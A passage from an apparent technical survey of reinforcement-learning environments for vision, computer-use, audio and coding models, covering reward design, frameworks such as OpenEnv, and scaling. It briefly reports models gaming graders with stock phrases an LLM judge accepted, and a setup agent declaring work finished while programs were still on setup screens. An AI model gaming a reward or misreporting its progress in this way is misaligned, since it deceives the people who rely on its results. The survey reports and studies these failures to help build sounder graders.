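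Wang and colleagues instead made the model write down what it saw and what it expected to happen next. The model's average score was 0.28 when it only gave actions, 0.67 when it could reason freely and 0.76 when it had to describe the current state and predict the next one. Adding a reward at each turn for accurate descriptions, together with finer credit assignment, raised the average to 0.82. An LLM judge compared the descriptions with the objects' true positions, which the simulator supplied, but some models learned stock phrases that the judge accepted. The method suits simulators because they track the true state, whereas photographs have to be labeled by someone first.

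### Exact answers and overlapping boxes

The easiest visual tasks to grade have one short answer. Verma trained a model to count objects in CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes, rewarding it only for the exact number. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 100% in roughly 127 training steps, which took an hour.

Pointing to an object needs a more forgiving grader, since two people who draw a box around the same cup will rarely choose identical corners. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU):

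IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area that the boxes cover

Suppose the true box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200), in pixels, and the model's box runs from (120, 110) to (220, 210). Each has an area of 10,000. They overlap from 120 to 200 horizontally and from 110 to 200 vertically, so the shared area is 80 × 90 = 7,200. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or about 0.56. This number can serve directly as the reward.

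Drawing a huge box doesn't help. A box around an entire image of 400 by 300 pixels would include the whole object but score only 10,000 / 120,000, or 0.08. Verma therefore considers IoU hard to game, provided the program rejects malformed boxes, such as one whose right edge is to the left of its left edge. Such boxes can produce a negative area and a meaningless reward.

IoU is 0 for every box that misses the object, whether by one pixel or by the width of the image, so Verma isn't quite right to describe it as a slope that the model can climb from anywhere. If all the rollouts in a group miss, IoU gives GRPO no learning signal.

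In Verma's run on RefCOCO, where the model has to find an object from a phrase such as "the red cup on the left", IoU rose from 0.321 to 0.881 at step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. This was a single small run, but the drop is a good reason to save the model at intervals instead of keeping only the last version.

Drawing tasks have no single correct output, so their graders measure resemblance. In one VAGEN task, the model writes code that reproduces a picture, and two image-comparison networks score the result. The untrained model scored 0.54 on this task, compared with 0.14 on each of two grid puzzles. These scores are not directly comparable, because the first measures resemblance and the others are success rates, but VAGEN's overall averages combine them.

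### A long experiment with a video game

*Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, to play Super Mario Land over many turns. At each turn, the model received the instructions and the current screen, with no earlier images. It described the scene, reasoned about it and chose up to two of seven inputs, such as "right" and "a" for a running jump. The software held the chosen buttons down for a fixed number of frames, because the character hardly moves in a single frame of 1/60 second.

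The reward at turn t was the distance Mario moved forward:

rₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final position minus the starting position, so the model can't gain reward by walking back and forth. The software read the position, x, from the game's memory and did not give it to the model.

The researchers first took about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos, had OpenAI's o3 write a description and an action for each, and fine-tuned the model on these examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on five levels. Attempts on easy levels last longer and would otherwise supply most of the training data, so the software sampled each level in inverse proportion to the average length of its attempts.

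| Model | Average distance on the five levels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 270 |
| After fine-tuning only | 262 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 1,355 |
| After both stages | 1,512 |
| GPT-5.4, no training on the game | 310 |
| GLM-4.6V, no training on the game | 513 |
| Maximum possible | 2,316 |

Fine-tuning alone brought no gain, but it made the later reinforcement learning more effective. The comparison with GPT-5.4 and GLM-4.6V mainly shows the value of training on the game, since neither model was trained on it in this experiment.

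The choice of algorithm mattered too. On one difficult stretch of the first level, none of the four versions of GRPO made much progress. PPO did much better, using a small image network to predict the future reward from each screen. Wang and colleagues also found GRPO weak on their visual tasks and attributed this to the variety of the rollouts. Attempts that begin alike soon lead to different scenes, so a great many are needed to tell which actions helped. But GRPO isn't always a poor choice. Meng and colleagues compared it with two related algorithms in 16 environments, and none of the three was best in all of them.

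The trained Mario player also improved somewhat outside the levels it had practiced. Starting from selected points in five levels left out of the reinforcement learning, it got 41.5% further than the original model, though some of the fine-tuning frames came from those levels. In Super Mario Bros., a different game, it got 23.1% further. Both gains are small compared with the more than fivefold improvement on the training levels. Its scores on three general image benchmarks stayed within about two points of the original model's.

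VAGEN covers a wider range of tasks, including finding objects in a simulated home and controlling a robot arm. Training raised the average score of its model, which has only 3 billion weights, from 0.21 to 0.82. GPT-5, which was not trained on the tasks, scored 0.75. The robot-arm part of this comparison is weak, because every success rate on the individual arm tasks is a multiple of one eighth, to within rounding, which suggests that each rate comes from very few test cases.

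### Turning ordinary software into environments

In a computer-use environment, the model receives screenshots and replies with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Setting one up means installing a program, configuring it and filling it with believable data, which can take an expert weeks. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses AI agents to do this setup.

They began with a list of about 16,600 programs and used US employment and wage data to estimate how much economic activity depends on each. About 3,400 were free to use, had a graphical interface and needed no online account or special hardware. The researchers chose 200 of them, ranging from office software to tools for astronomy and medical imaging. The agents then worked as follows:

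1. A building agent writes scripts that install the program, load realistic data and prepare the starting point of a task. It runs the program and saves screenshots and logs as evidence.
2. An auditing agent checks the evidence against a list of requirements. It can also read the scripts and run the program itself.
3. The building agent fixes the problems, and the cycle repeats. It records what it learned in shared notes, so later programs take less time.
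4. A strong agent writes and tries out about five tasks per program. A cheaper model uses them as examples to write 75 more, and another model discards tasks whose opening screen doesn't match the instructions.

The audit exists because the building agent often declared a job finished while the program was still on a setup screen or contained placeholder data. In a trial on ten programs, auditors based on a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than auditors based on the same model, though most were minor. With the example tasks in step 4, 88.9% of the new tasks started correctly, compared with 55.2% without them.

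The result is CUA-World, a collection of 12,103 tasks on Linux, Windows and Android. A grader model evaluates screenshots of each attempt using a checklist and facts from the setup scripts that the model attempting the task never sees. One task is to find a drone operator's total flight time in October 2023. The scripts contain two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with flights by other operators or in other months, so the grader can check the answer against the correct total of 135 minutes.

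This grader agreed with human judgments on 93.3% of 60 attempts. A model that gave a single verdict without a checklist agreed on 81.7%. Checking programs written by a model agreed on only 43.3%, mostly because they could not read the saved files. Programs written by hand might do much better. All 60 attempts came from Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the default grader, so agreement could be lower for other models' work.

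Gemini 3 Flash completed 22.6% of the ordinary test tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 3% of a harder set of 200 tasks with a limit of $5 per attempt, and 27.5% with no cost limit and up to 2,000 steps, at about $18 per attempt. Newer models would probably do better, but at these prices long screen tasks are expensive to use for training, which needs many attempts at each task.

*Gym-Anything* used imitation rather than reinforcement learning to train a model with 2 billion weights. Fine-tuning on roughly 2,000 successful rollouts from a stronger model raised the smaller model's pass rate from 1.6% to 4.4%. Reinforcement learning from the original model would have been difficult with a pass-or-fail reward, because at a pass rate of 1.6% most groups of eight rollouts would contain no success. The checklist's partial credit might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

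Skill with one program carried over only weakly to others. The researchers compared training on a quarter or half of the 200 programs with training on all of them. With partial training, the model achieved 65% to 87% of the full improvement on the programs it had trained on and 22% to 27% on the rest. To train a model to use a particular program, it therefore helps to have tasks in that program.

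Many commercial services run only online, so developers often train on cloned websites instead. A clone contains only the behavior its builder thought to include. A copied shop may have convincing product pages but a search box that handles only a few expected phrases, items that never sell out and buttons that do nothing. The model can then learn habits that work only in the copy. Aggarwal and colleagues mention GUI-Genesis, which builds lightweight replicas from recorded use of an app. These replicas are likely to be least accurate in the parts of the app that nobody clicked on during the recording. Training on real software avoids much of this problem, but Aggarwal and colleagues had to substitute a similar program when one could not run in a sandbox, and a developer who needs the original service may have no alternative to a clone.

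### Questions about a recording

In the simplest audio environment, the model receives a recording and answers a multiple-choice question about it. *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), an early example, gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. *AudSemThinker* (2025) also uses multiple choice, because a program can easily check the chosen option, while a free-form description of a sound is much harder to grade.

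These environments have a weakness that is easy to overlook, since the model may not need to listen. Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 questions from MMAU, a benchmark about speech, music and other sounds. They then repeated the test without the recordings:

| Training | Test with sound | Test without sound |
|---|---|---|
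| None | 65.9% | 49.3% |
| Audio questions with recordings | 68.6% | 51.7% |
| The same questions without recordings | 65.6% | 49.2% |
| Written science questions | 68.2% | 51.7% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the untrained model could answer many questions from the wording alone. Training on science questions without any sound also improved the audio score almost as much as training on recordings. The 0.4-point difference is well within the uncertainty of a test this size, where each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. An older model, Qwen2-Audio, gained 10.5 points from training on recordings and 7.5 from the science questions.

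The reward in this environment was correct in every case, but much of the improvement had little to do with hearing. Anyone who reports a gain in perception should also test the model with the sound or image removed, which takes little effort.

Rouditchenko and colleagues got their best MMAU score, 71.3%, by training on questions that ChatGPT wrote from automatic descriptions of recordings. Some descriptions mentioned music that wasn't there, but the questions still worked better than human-written ones about the same recordings, so some error in the answers doesn't necessarily ruin training.

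### Word error rate

In speech recognition, the model turns a recording into text, and the grader compares the text with a correct transcript. The standard measure is the *word error rate* (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a customer says "please transfer fifty pounds to my savings account" and the model writes "please transfer fifteen pounds to savings account now". It has replaced "fifty", left out "my" and added "now". The WER is 3/8, or 0.375, and the usual reward, 1 − WER, is 0.625.

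This reward weights all words equally. Leaving out "please" lowers it by one eighth, and so does changing "fifty pounds" to "fifteen pounds". *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) therefore adds a reward for getting keywords right, and sets the reward to −1 if the model translates the speech into another language instead of transcribing it. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) applies the same penalty to repeated or invented text.

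Two details of the error-rate calculation can affect training. The grader counts "50" and "fifty" as different words unless it converts both to one form, which *NIM4-ASR* (2026) does before counting errors. Extra words in a transcript can also push the error rate above 1. If the grader then sets negative rewards to 0, a bad transcript and a terrible one score the same, so *NIM4-ASR* uses a reward that distinguishes them.

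Rewarding the whole transcript can work much better than imitation when the training recordings are artificial. Kumar and colleagues wanted to adapt a recognizer to telephone calls with a bank, where privacy rules make real recordings hard to obtain. They generated 54 hours of synthetic speech from transcripts and tested the trained models on real calls:

| Training | WER with synthetic speech | WER with real speech |
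|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.71% | 10.27% |
| GRPO | 22.09% | 10.78% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 20.21% | 9.49% |

After fine-tuning, the model often kept writing words that nobody had said. Most of the improvement on synthetic speech came from GRPO reducing these added words by making the model better at stopping. With real recordings, GRPO alone was slightly worse than fine-tuning. Real speech remained far more valuable than synthetic speech, because GRPO with 54 synthetic hours and only five real ones reached 15.51%.

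The researchers also tried rewards based on character errors, transcript length and combinations of these. A reward of 1 − WER alone gave the lowest word error rate, 16.77%, though one combination came within 0.04 points.

Papers in this field often report relative improvements, which sound larger than absolute ones. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu et al., 2025) reports relative reductions in word error rate of up to 18.4%. An 18.4% reduction would lower a 10% error rate to about 8.2%.

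### Grading generated speech

When the model produces speech, the grader can run a speech recognizer on the recording and compare the transcript with the intended text. This comparison can't distinguish the recognizer's mistakes from the model's. Good speech also takes more than clear words, so most systems also measure how closely the voice resembles a sample. *SwanVoice* (2026) gives pronunciation and voice similarity equal weight, and *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) adds an automatic score for sound quality.

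Rhythm, emphasis and emotion are harder to grade. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) argues that no program can check them and uses human preferences instead. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding a role-playing speech model only for accuracy tends to produce flat speech, while rewarding it only for style can produce "expressive gibberish". It therefore gives no reward when the character error rate exceeds a limit, however expressive the performance.

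*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) combines an accuracy score with a score from a critic, a model that judges how realistic the speech sounds. If the critic's scores varied much more than the accuracy scores, simply adding the two would make the reward depend almost entirely on the critic. The researchers therefore scale each score within its group, as GRPO does with rewards, before adding them. They also set a minimum for the standard deviation so that tiny differences between nearly identical recordings don't turn into large rewards.

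The critic is usually the weakest part of such a system. *GSRM* (2026) describes an attempt to train a critic for natural speech with reinforcement learning, using human ratings as the correct answers. The critic learned to give cautious scores that kept its expected penalty low, instead of scores that matched the ratings.

### Where public environments are few

Text has the most public environments, including the coding, command-line and web-research tasks in Prime Intellect's catalog. Among platforms that generate their own tasks, Meng and colleagues list four for text, with about 600 environments in total, and five for images, with about 255. Their own Gym-V accounts for 179 of the 255, and the other four have between 4 and just over 50 each. These counts depend on what each platform calls an environment, but text clearly had far more than images before Gym-V.

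Environments for image tasks that take several turns are scarcer. Gym-V has 74, and *VisGym* (2026) has 17, with solvers that generate examples for fine-tuning. Coverage of screen tasks has improved since CUA-World appeared, although its tasks come from only 200 programs and exclude most commercial online services.

Very few environments use video. Only 13 of Gym-V's environments involve continuous motion, and all 13 are based on old arcade games. None of the nine models that Meng and colleagues tested could finish the video task within the study's cost limit.

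Audio environments are the hardest to count. Li and colleagues divide environments into eight domains, including screen interfaces and games, but none for sound. Luo and colleagues classify environments by the kinds of input they combine, giving images, language and a robot's sense of its own position as examples. Recordings with transcripts or questions are plentiful, and a short grading program turns them into single-turn environments. But a voice assistant must handle interruptions, corrections and background noise over a whole conversation, and none of the audio experiments described here trains a model to do that.

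## Building an environment and connecting it to a trainer

When no public environment fits the job, a developer has to build one. An environment for repairing the calendar library that treats 2100 as a leap year is a convenient example because it needs all the usual parts: a task record, a container, tools, a reset, a loop of turns, a stopping rule, a grader and a teardown. The six frameworks that Kolavi and colleagues compared differ mainly in how they divide the work between the environment and the *trainer*, the software that updates the model's weights.

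### The task record and its container

The task record holds what the software needs to start an attempt and grade it:

```
task = {
    prompt:          "The library treats 2100 as a leap year ...",
    repository:      "calendar-lib",
    version:         "a41f09",
    image:           "calendar-lib-a41f09",
    hidden_tests:    "test_century_years.py",
    must_now_pass:   ["test_2100"],
    must_still_pass: ["test_2000", "test_2024"],
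    max_turns:       200
}
```

The test for the year 2000, which was a leap year, catches careless fixes that exclude every century year. Such a fix would pass the new test but fail this older one.

A record like this is hard to store as one row of a table because it includes files and tests. In the version of the SETA terminal tasks on the OpenReward hub, each task is a folder with a prompt, data files, a test script and a list of weights for turning test results into a score.

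The *image* is a saved template from which containers start. It's usually better to install the library's dependencies once and save the result in the image than to install them at the start of every attempt. All attempts then begin with the same files, without repeating the installation.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement on a large scale. To train a 106-billion-parameter model, the researchers prepared more than 20,000 images with code repositories already installed. Public image registries limit how often users can download images, and the traffic alone could delay a container's start by minutes. The researchers therefore ran their own registry, which lets a container start as soon as the most necessary parts of its image arrive. A new sandbox was ready in less than ten seconds.

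If many tasks share an image, the software can keep a pool of containers running and assign them immediately. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a framework for training models to use tools. The framework keeps such a pool for tasks that share a configuration, but creates containers on demand for software repair, where each task has its own repository.

### Tools and reset

Shell commands can search, read and test code, so a code-repair environment needs few tools. Senghaas and colleagues gave their model tools for running commands and editing files. One of the two harnesses they adapted also had a "finish" tool that took a written result. The model kept writing long results that nothing used, so they replaced the tool with a plain "submit" tool.

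More tools make sense when a single command isn't enough. OpenEnv's terminal environment has separate actions for starting a command, sending it input, viewing its output and stopping it, which lets a model start a web server and return to it later. It also has an action that runs the grading tests. A developer can reserve that action for the trainer by leaving it off the model's list of tools.

Tools can be Python functions or network services. Python functions take less work to write. Network services are easier to reuse with another model or framework because they usually describe their tools in a common format, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to list and call tools.

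The *reset* starts the container and returns the prompt. Every rollout needs its own sandbox, even when eight rollouts attempt the same task. If two of them shared one copy of the calendar library, one could pass because of an edit made in the other.

### The turn loop

The whole rollout fits in a few lines:

```
rollout(task, model):
    box = start_container(task.image)             # reset
    history = [task.prompt, tool_descriptions]
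    try:
        repeat up to task.max_turns times:        # turn loop
            action = model(history)
            if action is "submit": leave the loop
            history += [action, box.run(action)]
        reward = grade(box, task)                 # grading
    if the sandbox itself fails:
        reward = none
    finally:
        box.destroy()                             # teardown
    return history, reward
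```

Either the trainer or the harness can run this loop. Kolavi and colleagues had the trainer run it in all six frameworks, so the environment only responded to the model's actions. This method is easy to move between frameworks, and it gives the trainer direct access to the tokens and probabilities needed for the update.

The alternative is to place a complete coding harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, in the sandbox and let it run the loop, manage the context, retry failed tool calls and determine when the work is finished. This is attractive if people will use the trained model in that harness, because the model trains under the same conditions. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) attributes part of the improvement in commercial coding agents to this kind of training.

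Getting usable training data out of the harness is difficult. An ordinary transcript contains the model's words, but the trainer also needs the exact tokens, the probability the model gave each one, and a record of which tokens came from tools. Kolavi and colleagues warn that collecting this takes separate work for each harness. If the harness summarizes old messages to save space, the rollout is no longer one continuous text, because later turns follow the summary instead of the original messages.

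Some frameworks support both arrangements. In *MOLT* (2026), a developer can write a single step of an environment and leave text generation to the framework, or write an agent that makes its own calls to the model. For the calendar bug, a trainer-run loop is the simpler place to start. A developer who wants to improve a particular coding product has more reason to do the extra work of using that product's harness.

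### Stopping, grading and teardown

The model can end the rollout by submitting its work, but it may never do so. The environment therefore needs a limit on turns, and usually also on time and history length. Senghaas and colleagues allowed 200 turns.

A rollout that reaches the limit may still contain a correct fix. The developer can run the tests anyway or give the attempt a reward of 0. Running the tests gives a better measure of the repair, while an automatic 0 teaches the model to submit on time. Either choice is defensible, but the developer should record it. GEM, one of the six frameworks, has separate signals for attempts that finished and attempts that the software cut off, as CartPole does. Several others have a single "done" signal for both.

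Grading begins only after the model has stopped:

```
grade(box, task):
    box.copy_in(task.hidden_tests)
    results = box.run_tests()
    if every test in must_now_pass and must_still_pass passes:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Copying the tests in at this point keeps the model from reading or editing them during the attempt. Before training, the developer should confirm that the reference fix scores 1 and the untouched code scores 0.

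Sandbox failures need to be handled separately from the model's own failures. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project in which a model learned to paint with code. When the program that rendered the pictures timed out, or the scoring service was unavailable, the attempt got a 0, the same score as a bad painting. The developer, Sergio Paniego, changed the score to "none" and left those attempts out of the group. Senghaas and colleagues also excluded attempts whose sandbox had failed.

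A false zero can make GRPO penalize a correct attempt. Suppose four of eight attempts fix the calendar bug, so each success should have an advantage of +1.00. If the sandbox crashes while testing one of the four and the software records a 0, the group appears to have three successes. The correct repair then gets an advantage of about −0.77, and the update makes it less likely.

However, some failures should not be excluded. If the model's own code loops endlessly until it times out, the attempt should score 0. The grader has to distinguish sandbox failures from errors in the model's code, which is easier if the environment reports the cause of each failure.

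The teardown destroys the container or resets it for another rollout. Reuse is faster, but any file or background process left behind could affect the next attempt. Code repair changes so much inside the container that destroying it is safer. The teardown must also run after a crash, or abandoned containers will gradually use up the machine's memory.

### Where to compute the reward

Kolavi and colleagues describe four places to put the grading code:

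- **In the training script.** The environment returns text or other results, and the developer's own function scores them. SkyRL Gym and GEM belong here.
- **With each tool reply.** In the Open Reward Standard (ORS), every reply contains a reward and a signal that tells the trainer whether the attempt is over.
- **After the episode.** In NeMo Gym, the trainer's side makes a separate call to a "verify" function once the rollout has ended.
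- **In a rubric inside the environment.** OpenEnv and Verifiers provide components that a developer can combine into a score. In these frameworks, a "rubric" is a piece of software and may contain ordinary tests as well as an LLM judge.

For the calendar bug, all four can produce the same reward of 0 or 1, and GRPO would then make the same update. The choice mainly affects what the grader can access. A training script that receives only the model's last message can't run the tests, because the tests need the repaired files. The environment would have to send back the test results or the changed code before destroying the container.

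Returning a reward with each tool reply makes sense when intermediate results have a clear value, as in a game with points. In code repair, most replies would carry a reward of 0, and only the reply to "submit" would matter. Grading after the episode suits tasks where success depends on the final state. NVIDIA's *Overview* of NeMo Gym describes an office environment with 26 tools and five databases, covering email, calendars and customer records. The grader carries out the model's actions and the reference actions on fresh copies of the databases, then compares the results. The model can get full credit for a different sequence of actions if it leaves the databases in the same state.

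Rubrics are most useful when a score has several parts. OpenEnv's *Concepts* lists components for adding weighted scores, applying them in sequence or making one score a condition for another. A developer could require the old tests to pass before giving any credit for the new one.

The four categories mix who maintains the grading code with when it runs. OpenEnv calls its rubric at each step, though the rubric can withhold the reward until the end. The version of Verifiers that Senghaas and colleagues used calculated its final scores after the rollout, so its timing resembled NeMo Gym's, although Kolavi and colleagues group it with OpenEnv. SkyRL Gym and GEM, like OpenEnv, return the reward from the environment's step function. Kolavi and colleagues call the reward in SkyRL Gym and GEM external because these two frameworks provide no scoring tools, but the developer's code can still run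 inside the environment.

### Inside the training process or on a server

The frameworks differ most in where the environment runs. An *in-process* environment is a Python object inside the training software, while a *server* environment is a separate program that the trainer contacts over a network.

| Framework | Developer | Where it runs | Reward | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv | Meta and Hugging Face | Server | Rubric in the environment | Supplied by the user |
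| NeMo Gym | NVIDIA | Server | After the episode | Prepared data files |
| Open Reward Standard | General Reasoning | Server | With each tool reply | Listed by the server |
| Verifiers | Prime Intellect | In-process | Rubric in the environment | Dataset included with the environment |
| SkyRL Gym | NovaSky group, Berkeley | In-process | User's own function | Supplied by the user |
| GEM | Axon-RL | In-process | User's own function | Built-in environments |

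In-process environments are easier to write than server-based ones. Kolavi and colleagues had Claude build Wordle in all six frameworks. It finished the in-process versions in minutes but needed further rounds on the server versions to get the containers and deployment settings right. In-process environments also start in under a millisecond and have no network delay.

An in-process environment shares one installation with the trainer. If they need different versions of the same package, one of them may not run, and a crash in the environment can stop the training. A server keeps the two apart and can run on cheap machines without the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) used for training. Kolavi and colleagues therefore recommend in-process environments for games, mathematics and text puzzles, and servers for code, shells and browsers.

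This difference shrinks when the code runs in a remote sandbox, because the sandbox provides the isolation and an in-process environment only forwards commands. *INTELLECT-3* combined Verifiers with remote sandboxes in this way. A group that already uses Prime Intellect's or NVIDIA's trainer will probably save more time by using the matching framework than by choosing one for its in-process or server design.

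The table shows the frameworks as they were in early May 2026, and some entries have changed. *Verifiers* introduced a new design on May 7, two days after the comparison appeared, according to its release log. Prime Intellect has since released version 0.2.0 with a preview of the rewritten core. The new core divides an environment into a *taskset* with the data, tools and scoring, a harness that attempts the task, and a *runtime* in which the harness runs. A developer could therefore keep the calendar task unchanged and switch the harness from a simple loop to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenEnv has also added functions for listing tasks since the comparison.

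### Keeping the trainer supplied

A server can run the rollout as well as the environment. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the trainer submits a job over the network and receives a finished trajectory and its reward. Separate groups of workers prepare sandboxes, run the agent and grade the result, so a slow test doesn't prevent another sandbox from starting. A developer can add a new kind of task on the server without changing the trainer.

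Rollouts take very different amounts of time, so if a trainer waits for a whole batch, one rollout that uses all 200 turns can leave many GPUs idle. Senghaas and colleagues avoided this by starting a new group of rollouts whenever one finished. They also updated the model's weights while rollouts were in progress, so a single rollout could come from more than one version of the policy. To limit this mismatch, the software discarded rollouts that had passed through too many versions.

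### Room for 512 attempts at once

Even a modest training step, with 64 prompts and eight attempts at each, needs 512 environments if all the attempts run at the same time.

*Scaling OpenEnv* (2026) tested how many sessions an environment server could hold. The table gives the highest number at which at least 95% of the sessions succeeded:

| Server | Processor cores | Sessions | Sessions per core |
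|---|---|---|---|
| Free Hugging Face host | 2 | 128 | 64 |
| One cluster node | 48 | 512 | 10.7 |
| Local machine | 8 | 2,048 | 256 |
| Two cluster nodes with a load balancer | 96 | 16,384 | 170.7 |

The free host would have to run the 512 attempts in four rounds. A local machine could run more than 512 at once, and using Docker, the usual software for running containers, did not change its limit. The default settings allow only 400 sessions, 100 for each of four worker processes, so a user has to raise them before running 512.

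The cluster node held a quarter as many sessions as the local machine despite having six times as many cores, so processing power doesn't explain these limits. *Scaling OpenEnv* tentatively attributes the difference to network overhead and connection limits. The two-node system at first held only 128 sessions. Kolavi and colleagues report that correcting the settings of Envoy, the load balancer that distributes connections between servers, raised this to 16,384.

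OpenEnv can use WebSocket, which keeps a connection open for the whole session, or separate HTTP requests. With HTTP, the success rate dropped significantly beyond 32 sessions. But a WebSocket session has to stay on the same server, which makes it harder to spread the load. For thousands of environments, Kolavi and colleagues prefer separate requests that each carry a session number.

*Scaling OpenEnv* concludes that capacity grows linearly as nodes are added. The published results don't establish this, because they include only one multi-node system, and its capacity on two nodes was 32 times that of one node mostly because the setup was different.

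A larger reason for caution is that the benchmark environment can only wait for a given number of seconds, as Meta's code shows. In this test, the wait was one second. The environment doesn't install a repository, edit a file or run any tests. The results therefore show how many open sessions a server can manage, but they show little about how many calendar libraries it could test at once. Even with such a simple action, the two-node system handled only 518 requests per second, so giving each of 16,384 sessions one turn would take about 32 seconds.

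Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for single-answer programming problems. They initially controlled them through Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers across many machines. Every command passed through Kubernetes' central control software and database, which became overloaded. The delay rose to 2.5 seconds per command, even for commands that took milliseconds to run. At that rate, a repair with 200 commands would include more than eight minutes of waiting.

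They solved this by sending commands directly to the sandboxes. They also aimed to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine, which is possible because a sandbox does nothing while the model is writing. At that density, 512 attempts need two machines. Projects whose tests are slow or use a lot of memory would need more machines, so a developer should measure a few real rollouts before renting hardware.

### Setting the difficulty

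A model can learn nothing from a working environment if the tasks are too easy or too hard, because GRPO provides a learning signal only when scores within a group differ. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, which is near the practical limit. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

The share of groups that contain both a success and a failure follows from the pass rate p and the group size G:

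share = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18% | 80% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |

A task with a 70% pass rate gives useful groups as often as one with a 30% pass rate, so the reason for retiring it must be that the model has more left to learn from harder tasks. Retiring it makes sense for a company with a large supply of new tasks, but a research group with only a few hundred could reasonably keep each one longer.

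When a task's pass rate is very low, it's hard to tell whether the task is difficult or impossible. A task with a true pass rate of 2.5% needs about 119 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which fits the interviewees' rule of one success in 64 or 128. If every attempt fails, one founder would keep the task only if a person could solve it without seeing the answer. Such a task may become useful later. Another interviewee recommended mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may begin to solve the hardest ones after learning from the easier ones.

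Pass rates change during training, so a single test beforehand isn't enough. *INTELLECT-3* sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools according to how often the model solved them, and the researchers could adjust how many came from each pool. The software also discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Before training, the researchers estimated difficulty with a much smaller model, using 8 or 16 attempts per problem. They used these estimates to find easy problems, which takes little compute. A small model would be a poor way to find impossible problems, because a larger model may solve many that the small one can't.

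The developer can also change a task's difficulty by rewording the prompt, without changing the underlying problem. In Calendar Gym, a meeting-scheduling environment built by the data supplier Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave exact calendar identifiers, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks were described in ordinary language. In the leap-year task, naming the faulty file in the prompt would make the repair easier, but the agent would no longer practice finding the file.

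### OpenEnv as a common standard

OpenEnv has come closest to a shared interface for these environments. Meta and Hugging Face launched it on October 23, 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) announced a draft specification, version 0.1, with functions to start an environment, take a step and close it. Any trainer that could call these functions was meant to work with any environment that provided them, much as Gym had allowed with Atari games.

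On June 8, 2026, a committee took over coordination of OpenEnv. Its first members included Meta's PyTorch group, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Prime Intellect. It is encouraging that NVIDIA and Prime Intellect joined, since each has a competing framework. OpenEnv's documentation later also listed Microsoft and RadixArk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members, so the committee represents open-source training better than it does the largest companies' private environments.

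OpenEnv then moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open standards for AI agents. The foundation's technical committee approved the project on October 6, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum (Park, 2026, *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류*). The foundation announced it on October 22 as one of four new projects, alongside OpenSandbox, Alibaba's system for running sandboxes (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

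The foundation admitted OpenEnv at its "Growth" stage. Surtani (2026), the foundation's technology chief, explains that this stage has required successful, widespread production use, and that a lower stage now exists for younger projects. Yet the documentation for OpenEnv 0.4.1 described the software as experimental, with bugs and changes to be expected. Both can be true, because people often rely on software before its interface is stable. Park notes that version 0.9.0 appeared on October 15 and version 0.10.0 a week later, so developers should still pin the exact version.

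OpenEnv's handling of rewards has also been unsettled. According to its *Concepts* page, rewards are computed inside the environment, not by external code. But when Hugging Face announced the committee, it described OpenEnv as "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and planned to let other libraries define the reward.

### What a shared interface leaves open

OpenEnv standardizes how a trainer starts an attempt, sends an action and receives the result. Each environment still defines its own actions, observations, stopping rule and scoring. For example, two calendar-repair environments could both follow OpenEnv even if one allowed 200 turns and the other 50. A trainer could connect to either without new code, but the two pass rates would not be comparable.

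*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which connects agents to different environments through a similar interface, counts the task description, the meaning of each action, the format of the observations and the rules for ending an attempt as part of the environment's specification. Any change to these creates a new version. OpenEnv's example manifest, the file that identifies an environment, is less complete. It contains a version number, the action and observation types and a default container image, but no turn limit, harness or grader.

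Even with a shared interface, a reward of 0 can mean a failed test, an attempt that ran out of turns or a sandbox that never started. A trainer will treat all three as poor work by the model unless the environment reports them separately. Developers who publish an environment should document these cases along with the functions that a trainer calls.

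## Rewarding tasks that take many steps

A reward at the end of a long task is useful only if some rollouts reach it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the rollout. The chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and about 35% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. Those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. If the probability of success per step drops to 0.8, about 1% of rollouts succeed and 91% of groups contain no success.

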